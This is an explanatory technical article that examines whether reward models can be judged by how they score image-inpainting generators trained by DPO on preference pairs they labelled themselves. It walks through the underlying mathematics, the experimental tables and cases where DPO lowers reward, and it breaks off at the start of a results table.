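# Are reward models reliable evaluators of models trained on the preferences they labelled?

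## What is the oracle reward model test, and why is it used?

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and an output, such as an image or a text, and returns a number meant to express how good the output is for that prompt. Developers use reward models to train generators, the models that produce the outputs, and to compare finished generators. The oracle reward model test concerns experiments in which the same reward model picks the better and worse outputs used to train a generator and then scores the trained generator. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, hold that an accurate reward model should give that generator a high score, and they treat a reward model that does not as an unreliable evaluator.

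Their subject is image inpainting. The user supplies an image, a mask marking the region to replace, and a text prompt describing what should appear there. The generator fills the region to fit both the prompt and the surroundings. Many fillings can be acceptable, so researchers cannot judge which is best by comparing them with one correct picture, and use human preferences instead.

Preferences usually come as preference pairs: two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as dispreferred. Most reward models learn from pairs that people have marked, and the usual link between a score and a choice is the Bradley–Terry model,

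$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 percent. The formula depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt would change no probability. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of quality. It recommends checking a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held back from training, by its calibration (whether people prefer an output about 88 percent of the time when the model gives it an 88 percent probability), and by its behaviour in later use, which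 the oracle test checks.

### From preference pairs to a trained generator

The established route from preferences to a better generator runs through reinforcement learning. The generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm nudges the generator towards higher scores while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. Formally, the algorithm looks for the generator $\pi$ that maximises

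$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator produces output $y$ for prompt $x$. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference, a frozen copy of the generator before training, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the generator's output distribution differs from the reference's. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

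Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to aim at the same optimum without the reinforcement learning loop. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution of the problem above:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

In words, the best generator is the old one with the probability of each output multiplied by a factor that grows with the output's reward; $Z(x)$ only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, because both outputs of a pair share a prompt. What remains is a loss that mentions the generator and the pairs and nothing else:

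$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The preferred output is $y_w$ (for "win") and the less preferred one is $y_l$ (for "lose"). The generator in training is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs. The quantity $h_\theta$ is positive for an output that training has made more probable and negative for one that it has made less probable. Lowering the loss makes $y_w$ more probable relative to $y_l$ than it was under the reference. Rafailov and colleagues show that the pairs the generator still orders wrongly contribute most to the gradient.

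No reward appears in this loss. When a reward model supplies the labels, it influences training only by choosing which output is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. The size of the gap between their rewards does not affect the loss.

Image generators need one more step. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many small steps, so a direct application of DPO would have to deal with the entire path from noise to picture. *Diffusion-DPO*, the standard adaptation, avoids this. As *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains, the adaptation replaces the loss over whole paths with an upper bound and then approximates the probabilities by ordinary denoising errors. In the form that Shen and colleagues use, the loss is

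$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big((\mathcal{L}^{w}_{\theta} - \mathcal{L}^{w}_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (\mathcal{L}^{l}_{\theta} - \mathcal{L}^{l}_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{L}^{w}_{\theta}$ is the error of the generator in training when it denoises a noisy version of the preferred image, and $\mathcal{L}^{w}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the error of the reference on the same image. The terms with $l$ are the same quantities for the dispreferred image. A lower error is a proxy for a higher probability. Since these errors differ only slightly between the two generators, $\beta$ has to be large. For example, if $\beta = 2000$ and the error has fallen by 0.0005 on the preferred image and risen by 0.0005 on the dispreferred image, the inner bracket is $-0.001$ and the argument of $\sigma$ is 2. The loss for this pair then drops from 0.69 at the start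 of training to 0.13.

### The experiment

Shen and colleagues test which off-the-shelf reward models produce good training data for inpainting, using the same four steps for each one.

1. They take prompts and masked images from BrushData, an inpainting dataset. For each prompt, the untrained generator produces 16 candidate fillings from 16 random seeds, the numbers that fix the initial noise.
2. The reward model scores the 16 candidates. The highest-scoring one becomes the preferred image of the pair and the lowest-scoring one the dispreferred image. The other 14 play no further part.
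3. DPO trains the generator on these pairs, with a learning rate of 1e-7, $\beta = 2000$ and 2,000 training steps. These settings stay the same from one reward model to the next, so only the choice of labeller varies.
4. The trained generator fills in the images of two benchmarks, and all nine reward models score the results, including the one that labelled the pairs.

The nine differ widely in what they compute. Several build on CLIP, a network that maps images and texts to vectors (embeddings) so that an image and a fitting caption have nearby vectors.

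| Reward model | How the score arises |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Similarity between the CLIP embeddings of image and prompt |
| Aesthetic | Prediction of human aesthetic ratings from the image's CLIP embedding |
| ImageReward | BLIP, a vision-language model, fine-tuned on 137,000 preference samples |
| PickScore | CLIP-based model trained on users' choices among more than 500,000 generated images |
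| HPSv2 | CLIP-based model trained on 798,000 human preferences over 433,000 pairs |
| VQAScore | Probability that a question-answering model replies "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt |
| UnifiedReward | One model for judging both image generation and image understanding |
| Perception Encoder | Embeddings from large-scale contrastive training on images and texts |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, trained on 1.5 million annotated pairs |

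The whole procedure runs twice, on two generators with different architectures. BrushNet is a diffusion model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (*BrushNet*, 2024). It uses a U-Net, an older convolutional design. FLUX.1 Fill, from Black Forest Labs, is a transformer trained by flow matching, a method related to diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image. A result that holds for both generators is less likely to be specific to one architecture.

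The two benchmarks also differ. EditBench, from *Imagen Editor and EditBench* (2022), covers attributes, objects and scenes. According to *BrushEdit* (2024), it has only 240 images, half natural and half generated, each with a mask and a caption. BrushBench, the companion benchmark to BrushNet, also mixes natural and artificial images, and its masks follow the outlines of objects. The generator has to fill the object's area in some cases and everything around it in others.

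The test compares a trained generator's scores with two reference points. The baseline is the generator before any DPO training. The random control is the generator after DPO training on image pairs whose preferred image was chosen at random. If a trained generator beats the baseline but not the random control, its improvement may come from the extra training rather than the labels.

Two other participants do only one of the two jobs. Ensemble labels by ranking the 16 candidates under every reward model, averaging the ranks, and pairing the images with the best and worst averages. GPT-4 scores each result, giving up to 40 points for aesthetic quality, 30 for structural coherence and 30 for fit with the prompt. Shen and colleagues include it as a "fair" outside evaluator.

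The result is a cross-evaluation table for each generator, with one row for each labeller and one column for each evaluator on each benchmark. The extract below gives some of BrushNet's results on BrushBench as an example.

| Labeller | Scored by Aesthetic | Scored by PickScore | Scored by HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 6.425 | 22.133 | 27.509 |
| Chance (random control) | 6.424 | 22.130 | 27.501 |
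| Aesthetic | **6.477** | 22.221 | 27.594 |
| PickScore | 6.454 | **22.254** | 27.322 |
| HPSv2 | 6.476 | 22.137 | **27.818** |

Each evaluator has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a column. The bold numbers on the diagonal are the oracle tests, where the labeller and evaluator are the same reward model. PickScore gives the untrained BrushNet 22.133 and the BrushNet trained on PickScore's pairs 22.254, so PickScore passes here, as do Aesthetic and HPSv2. Off the diagonal, however, HPSv2 gives the PickScore-trained generator 27.322, which is below the baseline. The full tables contain 36 oracle tests, one for each combination of nine reward models, two benchmarks and two generators.

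Shen and colleagues set no threshold for how high a reward model must score its own generator. They describe failure as a case where that score can fall below the baseline or the random control, and in practice the test relies on this comparison. A stricter test could require a reward model to score its own generator above all others. Aesthetic would fail that test on BrushBench, because it gives 6.485 to the BrushNet trained on Ensemble's pairs and 6.477 to the one trained on its own.

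In the oracle test, a reward model's "own preference data" means the pairs it labelled itself. For PickScore, these are pairs of candidates from BrushNet or FLUX.1 Fill, not the large collection of human choices it learned from. No human labelled any of these pairs. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches a caption, never learned from preference pairs, but it has its own preference data in this sense once it has ranked 16 candidates. The test therefore doesn't directly measure how well a reward model reproduces the human data it learned from. It compares two uses of the same scoring function, labelling pairs before training and evaluating the trained model afterwards.

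### Where the word "oracle" comes from

Shen and colleagues cite Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, for the term "oracle reward model", but that paper addresses a different problem. Ma, Tong and colleagues try to get better images from a finished diffusion model, without any training, by using more computation during generation. Some starting noises lead to better images than others, so they search for good ones, using a scoring function they call a verifier to decide which candidates to keep.

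Their first experiment uses what they call an oracle verifier, which has full advance knowledge of how the final evaluation will work. The generator is SiT-XL, a diffusion transformer that makes pictures of the object classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The final evaluation uses two common measures, Inception Score and FID (Fréchet Inception Distance). Inception Score is higher when an image classifier recognises the pictures with confidence, and FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. The search draws many random noises, generates a picture from each and keeps the best. For Inception Score, the best picture is the one to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the intended class. For FID, it is the one that brings the statistics of the selected set closest to those of the real images. In both cases the verifier is the final measure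 itself, or the closest equivalent that works on single pictures.

Both measures improved substantially as the search grew. Ma and colleagues nonetheless call the result "merely proof-of-concept", since in most applications nobody knows the details of the final evaluation beforehand. The experiment confirms that search can help when the verifier is right, and it gives an idea of the best that search could achieve. It provides no evidence about the quality of the verifier, because selecting the highest of many scores and then reporting that same score raises the result whether or not the score measures anything of value.

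The later part of the paper makes the same point with reward models. On DrawBench, a set of 200 text prompts, a search guided by CLIPScore raised CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.82 and lowered the Aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.68. A search guided by Aesthetic raised Aesthetic to 6.38 and lowered CLIPScore to 0.69. Ma and colleagues report all of these scores, but their primary evidence comes only from verifiers that took no part in the search and from a language model used as a neutral grader. Much of the later inpainting study already appears in this paper, including an ensemble that averages ranks and an outside model as judge.

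Shen and colleagues also use the same model to select pictures and to judge the results, but they do it to test the reward model rather than to find an upper limit on the gains from search. In the search experiment, the final score is for the same picture that the verifier selected. In the inpainting experiment, the reward model selects among candidates for BrushData prompts, DPO then updates the generator's weights, and the updated generator produces new pictures for new prompts. The reward model scores these new pictures, which it never selected. Nothing in the procedure forces that score upwards, so the test can fail, and its result can therefore be informative. The inpainting study introduces the principle behind the test with the words "It is believed that" and gives no derivation or reference for it.

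Elsewhere in the literature on preferences, an oracle is usually a stand-in for the truth. In a typical example, *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) uses IMDb film reviews, which have no human preference labels. It therefore treats an existing sentiment classifier as the ground truth, converts its scores into preference probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula, and uses it to judge pairs of generated texts. This oracle cannot be wrong, because the experiment defines "better" as whatever the classifier scores higher. In the inpainting study, by contrast, a reward model is called an oracle because it both labels the training pairs and scores the result, and its accuracy is the open question. The two meanings are nearly the same in some experiments on language models, where whatever is defined as the truth also fills both roles.

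### What makes the test attractive

Researchers usually check a reward model by comparing its preferences with people's. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), a study of text models, uses a common measure called the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which the reward model's preference matches the human one. This requires human preference data, which may not exist for a specialised task like inpainting. In *PrefPaint*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of nearly 51,000 images with human preference annotations to train a reward model for inpainting. Few groups will pay to collect that much data just to check an existing reward model.

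Shen and colleagues did run a smaller human check, in which volunteers chose the better result in 500 pairs of inpainted images. GPT-4 agreed with them in 86 percent of cases, HPSv2 in 82, PickScore and Aesthetic in 80, and ImageReward in 77. The paper doesn't report agreement rates for the other five reward models, which include all three that fail the oracle test. For those three, the diagonal of the table is the main measurement behind the verdict that they are unreliable evaluators.

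The oracle test needs no human labels. Researchers who want to compare nine labellers must already train a generator for each, and if they score every generator with every reward model, the diagonal of the resulting table gives the oracle tests with no extra experiments. The test also applies to any scorer, including those, like CLIPScore, that never learned from preferences and therefore have no held-out preference pairs.

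### The test as a filter

Shen and colleagues use the test to choose their evaluators. They drop CLIPScore, VQAScore and Perception Encoder, which fail it, and keep Aesthetic, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2, UnifiedReward and HPSv3. These six evaluators are applied to two benchmarks, so the rest of the paper reports counts out of 12. For example, the BrushNet trained on HPSv2's pairs comes first or second in 4 of the 12 evaluations, and the FLUX.1 Fill trained on HPSv2's pairs does so in 9. For Ensemble's pairs, the counts are 11 for BrushNet and 7 for FLUX.1 Fill.

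The filter also affects how the labellers rank. In the published table for BrushNet, the three dropped evaluators place the HPSv2-trained generator first or second in five of their six columns. Including them would raise the count for HPSv2 from 4 out of 12 to 9 out of 18. For FLUX.1 Fill, the dropped evaluators add only two top-two places in six columns, so the share falls from 9 out of 12 to 11 out of 18. Shen and colleagues use the filtered counts to argue that HPSv2 shares biases with other reward models and that Ensemble is robust, so both arguments partly depend on whether the oracle test removed the right evaluators.

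The exclusion is incomplete. Ensemble averages the ranks from all nine reward models, so the three that failed as evaluators still help choose training pairs. The paper also reports their scores when it compares its final generators with other inpainting systems, where it describes them as "coarser metrics". The study appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, as *Image Inpainting with Preference Alignment*. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a longer version from June 2026, keeps the test, the three exclusions and the counts out of 12, and tries an Ensemble without VQAScore only in a late section.

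## Must an accurate reward model score its own trained model highly?

Shen and colleagues offer no argument for the principle behind the oracle test. Such an argument would need four premises:

1. The preference pairs reflect the reward model's scores.
2. DPO on those pairs raises the generator's average score on the training prompts.
3. The gain carries over to the prompts of the benchmark.
4. The benchmark average is precise enough to show the gain.

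If all four premises hold, the trained generator will score higher than the untrained one. The reward model's accuracy is not one of the premises, and the mathematics behind the second shows why.

### Why training should raise the score

For a single prompt, the objective that DPO shares with reinforcement learning is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}].$$

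Before training, the generator is the reference. The penalty is then zero, and $J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is simply the average reward at the start. The best generator $\pi^*$ has, by definition, a value of $J$ at least as high. Moving the penalty to the other side gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] \;\ge\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] \;\ge\; 0.$$

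The average reward at the optimum therefore exceeds the starting average by at least $\beta$ times the divergence. The divergence is zero only when the two generators are identical, so any optimum that differs from the starting generator has a higher average reward.

Suppose a generator produces three outputs with equal probability, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. The closed-form solution that Rafailov and colleagues use multiplies each probability by $e^{r}$, which is 1, 2.72 and 7.39 for the three outputs. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the mean reward rises from 1.0 to about 1.575. Because $\beta = 1$, the guaranteed minimum gain equals the divergence, about 0.27. The actual gain of about 0.575 is more than twice that.

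The gain can also be very small. With $\beta = 10$ the probabilities become 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, and the mean reaches only 1.07. When $\beta$ is large compared with the rewards, the gain is roughly the variance of the rewards divided by $\beta$. So if a reward model gives almost the same score to everything the generator produces, its mean score should rise only slightly.

### The guarantee holds for inaccurate reward models too

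This derivation does not require $r$ to agree with human judgement. A reward model that measured only a picture's average brightness would label the brightest of the 16 candidates as preferred and the darkest as dispreferred. DPO would then train the generator to make brighter pictures, and the brightness score would go up. This reward model would pass the oracle test even if people found the pictures worse.

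A different bad reward model would probably not raise its trained model's benchmark score. For example, a reward model could compute its score by scrambling the exact pixel values, so that changing one pixel produces an unrelated score. A sufficiently flexible generator could still learn which outputs score well on the training prompts, and the guarantee would hold there. But nothing it learned would help it on new prompts, such as those in the benchmark.

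So the test is sensitive to whether a score follows a pattern that the generator can learn and reuse. Accuracy matters indirectly, because human preferences presumably contain such patterns, and a reward model that tracks those preferences closely will contain them too. But brightness is a simpler pattern than human taste, and probably easier to learn. If a reward model fails the test, at least one of the four premises was false in that experiment, but the failure alone doesn't show which. An accurate reward model can fail because of DPO, the benchmark or the training settings.

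### What the preference pairs keep and lose

The first premise is the safest because, unless all 16 candidates tie, the preferred image in each pair has a higher score than the dispreferred one. The pair doesn't record the margin between the two scores, but the DPO loss doesn't use it. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) develops variants of DPO that use ratings as well as preferences, but the inpainting study uses the ordinary loss.

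The pairs also break an assumption in DPO's derivation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two outputs differ in reward by 2, the lower-scoring one should still win about 12 percent of comparisons. In the inpainting data it never wins. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give a formula that shows the effect. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, the optimal generator satisfies

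$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the right-hand side grows without limit. If the labels never vary, the loss keeps falling as the generator widens the gap between the two outputs, so no finite gap minimizes it. The learning rate and number of steps then determine how far the generator moves.

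If a generator can adjust the probability of each output separately, this does not stop the mean reward from rising. In the three-output example, the pair would contain the outputs with rewards 2 and 0. DPO would raise the probability of the first and lower that of the second, so the mean reward would rise from 1 towards 2.

Evidence from language models suggests that this selection rule can be too extreme. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) also had a reward model choose the best and worst of many sampled answers. As they increased the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 200, the trained models stopped improving or got worse on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The best-and-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss, but a dispreferred answer about two standard deviations below the mean score worked better than the worst one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct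 scored about 3 percentage points higher when trained on answers two standard deviations above and below the mean than when trained on the best and worst answers.

This is less worrying for the inpainting study than it may seem. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 16 scores is on average about 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, close to the position Xiao and colleagues recommend.

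### Does DPO raise the reward behind its labels?

The guarantee applies to the optimum, and real training runs stop well short of it. Chen and colleagues showed this in 2024 by measuring ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained generator gives the preferred output a higher probability than the dispreferred one. Well-known open models, such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60 percent on common preference datasets. On one dataset, Zephyr's accuracy, corrected for text length, was 54 percent, whereas perfect optimisation would typically have given 98 percent. Chen and colleagues also trained models themselves and found that, when validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference model had ordered wrongly.

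They trace the problem to the reference model. If it favours the wrong output by a log-probability difference of $c$, DPO corrects the order only once the loss on that pair falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, a plausible difference between two long texts, the loss has to fall from its initial 0.69 to 0.13.

A model's average reward can still rise when its ranking accuracy is low. Suppose a generator produces a bad output with reward 0 with probability 0.9 and a good output with reward 1 with probability 0.1. If training changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the bad output is still more likely, so ranking accuracy is still zero, but the average reward has doubled. Chen and colleagues' results show that DPO runs end far from the optimum, which makes a small gain more likely, but they don't show that the gain is negative.

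The inpainting runs probably ended far from the optimum too. Shen and colleagues later searched for better settings and chose learning rates 10 to 100 times higher for Ensemble and HPSv2, but kept the original rate for PickScore. The tuned settings don't include any of the three reward models that fail the test, so a higher learning rate might have changed their results.

#### A generator that gets worse under perfect conditions

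Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can lower the reward that produced its labels, even when it has unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and minimises its loss perfectly. This happens because the generator is a neural network with far fewer weights than possible outputs, so it can't change the probability of one output without changing others.

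Their example has three outputs, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The generator has one parameter, $\theta$, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta = 0$ all three are equally likely, and the mean reward is 1. Suppose nearly all the preference pairs compare A with C. People prefer A, so DPO increases $\theta$ to make A more probable than C. But a higher $\theta$ also makes B, the best output, less probable. At $\theta = 0.5$ the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the mean reward falls to 0.88.

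Reinforcement learning on the same rewards would have moved $\theta$ the other way. It can't end with a lower reward than it started with, because the starting generator is always one of the options it compares. DPO has this guarantee only if the generator is flexible enough to represent the ideal solution. Otherwise, the result depends on which outputs appear in the pairs.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also compares the two methods when the models are too limited. DPO can have the advantage if the reward model can't express the true reward but the generator can reach the best solution. That advantage is irrelevant to the oracle test, where the reward model's own scores are the reward that training should raise, but the generator's limits still matter there.

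Best-and-worst selection would fix the problem in Gopalan and colleagues' example, because it would compare B with C and push $\theta$ in the right direction. But a small change to the example brings the problem back. In the changed version, the generator's probabilities for the worst, middle and best outputs are proportional to 1, $e^{-\theta}$ and $e^{0.1\theta}$, and DPO trains on pairs of the best and worst outputs until $\theta = 1$. Two reward models then score the trained generator. They rank the three outputs identically but space their scores differently.

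| Output | Probability before | Probability after | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.33 | 0.15 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Best | 0.33 | 0.45 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean before training | | | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Mean after training | | | 1.18 | 0.91 |

Both reward models would choose the same pairs and produce the same trained generator. They rank every pair of outputs in the same order, so they are equally accurate against human preferences, whatever those preferences are. Yet the first fails the oracle test and the second passes. Much longer training would put nearly all the probability on the best output and raise both scores, but real runs stop before then. We can't infer from this artificial example how often the same thing happens with large image generators, but it shows that accuracy, as researchers usually measure it, doesn't determine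 whether a reward model passes the test.

#### When both images become less likely

DPO can make an image generator worse at denoising even the preferred images. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model BrushNet builds on, and tracked the denoising errors for the preferred and dispreferred images over 2,000 steps. Both errors tended to rise. The gap between them widened as intended and the loss fell, but only because the error for the dispreferred images rose faster.

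This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two images' changes in error. With $\beta = 2000$, if the preferred image's error rises by 0.001 and the other's rises by 0.002, the loss for the pair falls to 0.13. This is the same loss as in the earlier example, where the preferred image's error fell.

Fu and colleagues explain the effect using the gradient of each image's error, which is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error. DPO changes the weights to lower the preferred image's error and raise the other's. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the push to raise the other image's error can outweigh the push to lower the preferred image's, so both errors rise. In inpainting, the two images are identical outside the mask, so their gradients seem likely to be similar, though this is an inference.

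Language models behave in a similar way. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the probability of the preferred answer often falls during DPO, an effect known as likelihood displacement. It reports a trade-off between preventing this fall and widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. When the probabilities of both answers fall, other outputs must become more likely, and the reward model may never have scored them.

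The pairs do little to control where that probability goes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows theoretically that DPO receives no preference signal about outputs absent from the pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise finds that nothing explicitly pushes the model towards high-reward outputs missing from the data. The average reward may therefore rise or fall, depending on what the generator produces instead.

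However, Xiao and colleagues trained 84 language models, using 21 ways of choosing pairs for each of four starting models, and none ended below its starting model. This held even for pairs with a small difference in score, which worked poorly. They measured performance with AlpacaEval 2 rather than the reward model that chose the pairs, so this isn't an oracle test. But it suggests that outright decline is uncommon in ordinary use, and that a drop below the baseline needs an explanation beyond the general weaknesses of DPO.

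### From training prompts to a benchmark average

The guarantee covers only the prompts used in training. To do better on the benchmarks, the generator has to learn something that also raises the score on new images, masks and captions. This is easier with some scores than others. The generator can raise a brightness score on every prompt with one general change of style. Raising a score for how well a picture fits its caption takes a different change for each caption, so the generator has to become better at following prompts in general.

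Gopalan and colleagues trained language models with DPO on different datasets and measured how often the models favoured the correct or preferred answer. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on one part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, its accuracy on the rest rose by 57 percent relative to the starting model. When it trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by only 8 percent. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, training on part of another benchmark, RewardBench 2, raised accuracy on the rest by 55 percent, while training on UltraFeedback lowered it by 8 percent. These comparisons probably overstate the difficulty for inpainting, because they change the source of the preferences as well as the prompts, whereas the oracle test keeps the same reward model throughout.

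A real gain can be too small to detect. Suppose the change in score from the untrained to the trained generator varies between images with a standard deviation of $s$. On EditBench's 240 images, the standard error of the average change is then $s/\sqrt{240}$, or about $0.065s$, so a gain has to exceed roughly $0.13s$ to be distinguishable from chance. This threshold accounts only for variation between images, and repeating the training with new candidates and random seeds would add more. A cautious training run could easily produce a smaller gain, and the trained generator's measured average could then be above or below the untrained generator's.

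### How high is "highly"?

The four premises support a modest reading of "highly", in which the trained generator should score above the baseline and the random control. The guarantee covers only the baseline, but comparison with the random control can show a benefit that comparison with the baseline would miss. If training damages every generator a little, a reward model's generator may score below the baseline but above the control, which would suggest that the reward model's labels helped.

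The stronger reading, that a reward model should score its own generator above all others, doesn't follow from the premises even in the ideal case. The optimal generator maximizes $J$, the reward minus the penalty, so another generator can get a higher reward by moving further from the reference. In the three-output example, a second reward model with scores of 0, 2 and 4 would produce a generator with probabilities of about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. The first reward model would give that generator an average score of 1.85, compared with 1.575 for its own.

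Ordinary DPO ignores the size of the scores, so this exact mechanism cannot operate in the inpainting study. But one labeller's pairs may still be easier to learn from than another's, for example because the preferred and dispreferred images differ more obviously and consistently.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) find such differences between reward models used in reinforcement learning. They study reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the outputs that a generator is likely to produce. They prove that low variance slows improvement in both the reward model's own score and true quality, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time needed for a given gain scales with the variance to the power of $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward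 model can therefore train a model more slowly than a very inaccurate one. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a substitute reward sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, so the true reward would have failed the test under the stronger reading.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) identify one way this can happen in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In the simplest case they analyse, the push towards an output is its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. A mediocre output with probability 0.5 and a reward 0.1 above average gets a push of 0.05, while an excellent output with probability 0.001 and a reward 0.9 above average gets 0.0009. Training can therefore stall around the mediocre output for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre output a low score prevents this stall,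 and the true reward can rise faster than if training used it directly.

Both studies concern policy gradient methods, which use the size of each reward, so their theorems don't carry over to DPO. For example, compressing all of a reward model's scores would slow policy gradient training but leave its DPO pairs unchanged. The studies' broader finding, that a reward model's usefulness for training depends on the starting generator and the training method, is still a reason to reject the stronger reading. Aesthetic scores the BrushNet trained on Ensemble's pairs slightly higher than the one trained on Aesthetic's own pairs, but this may mean only that Ensemble's pairs were more effective for training the generator.

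## Which reward models fail the test, and by how much?

On the modest reading, a reward model passes an oracle test if it scores its own generator above both the baseline and the random control. CLIPScore, VQAScore and Perception Encoder each fail at least once, and together they fail 7 of the 36 tests, five of them with FLUX.1 Fill. Aesthetic, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2, UnifiedReward and HPSv3 pass all 24 of theirs.

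Yuan and colleagues' longer version of the inpainting study repeats the original's diagonal scores, baselines and random controls, so both versions get the same verdicts. In the tables below, "own" is a reward model's score for the generator trained on its own preference data. Bold marks an own score below at least one of the two reference points. ImageReward scores can be negative, and −0.377 is better than −1.296.

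**BrushNet**

| Reward model | BrushBench: own | Baseline | Control | EditBench: own | Baseline | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 26.461 | 26.415 | 26.441 | 27.710 | 27.337 | 27.631 |
| Aesthetic | 6.477 | 6.425 | 6.424 | 5.520 | 5.392 | 5.392 |
| ImageReward | 12.891 | 12.717 | 12.685 | −0.377 | −1.296 | −1.136 |
| PickScore | 22.254 | 22.133 | 22.130 | 20.732 | 20.616 | 20.642 |
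| HPSv2 | 27.818 | 27.509 | 27.501 | 23.742 | 23.076 | 23.067 |
| VQAScore | **9.038** | 9.060 | 9.050 | **6.879** | 6.770 | 6.917 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.329 | 3.303 | 3.302 | 2.155 | 2.100 | 2.110 |
| Perception Encoder | 26.310 | 26.290 | 26.292 | 26.515 | 26.410 | 26.422 |
| HPSv3 | 6.014 | 5.749 | 5.738 | 0.863 | 0.403 | 0.425 |

**FLUX.1 Fill**

| Reward model | BrushBench: own | Baseline | Control | EditBench: own | Baseline | Control |
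|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
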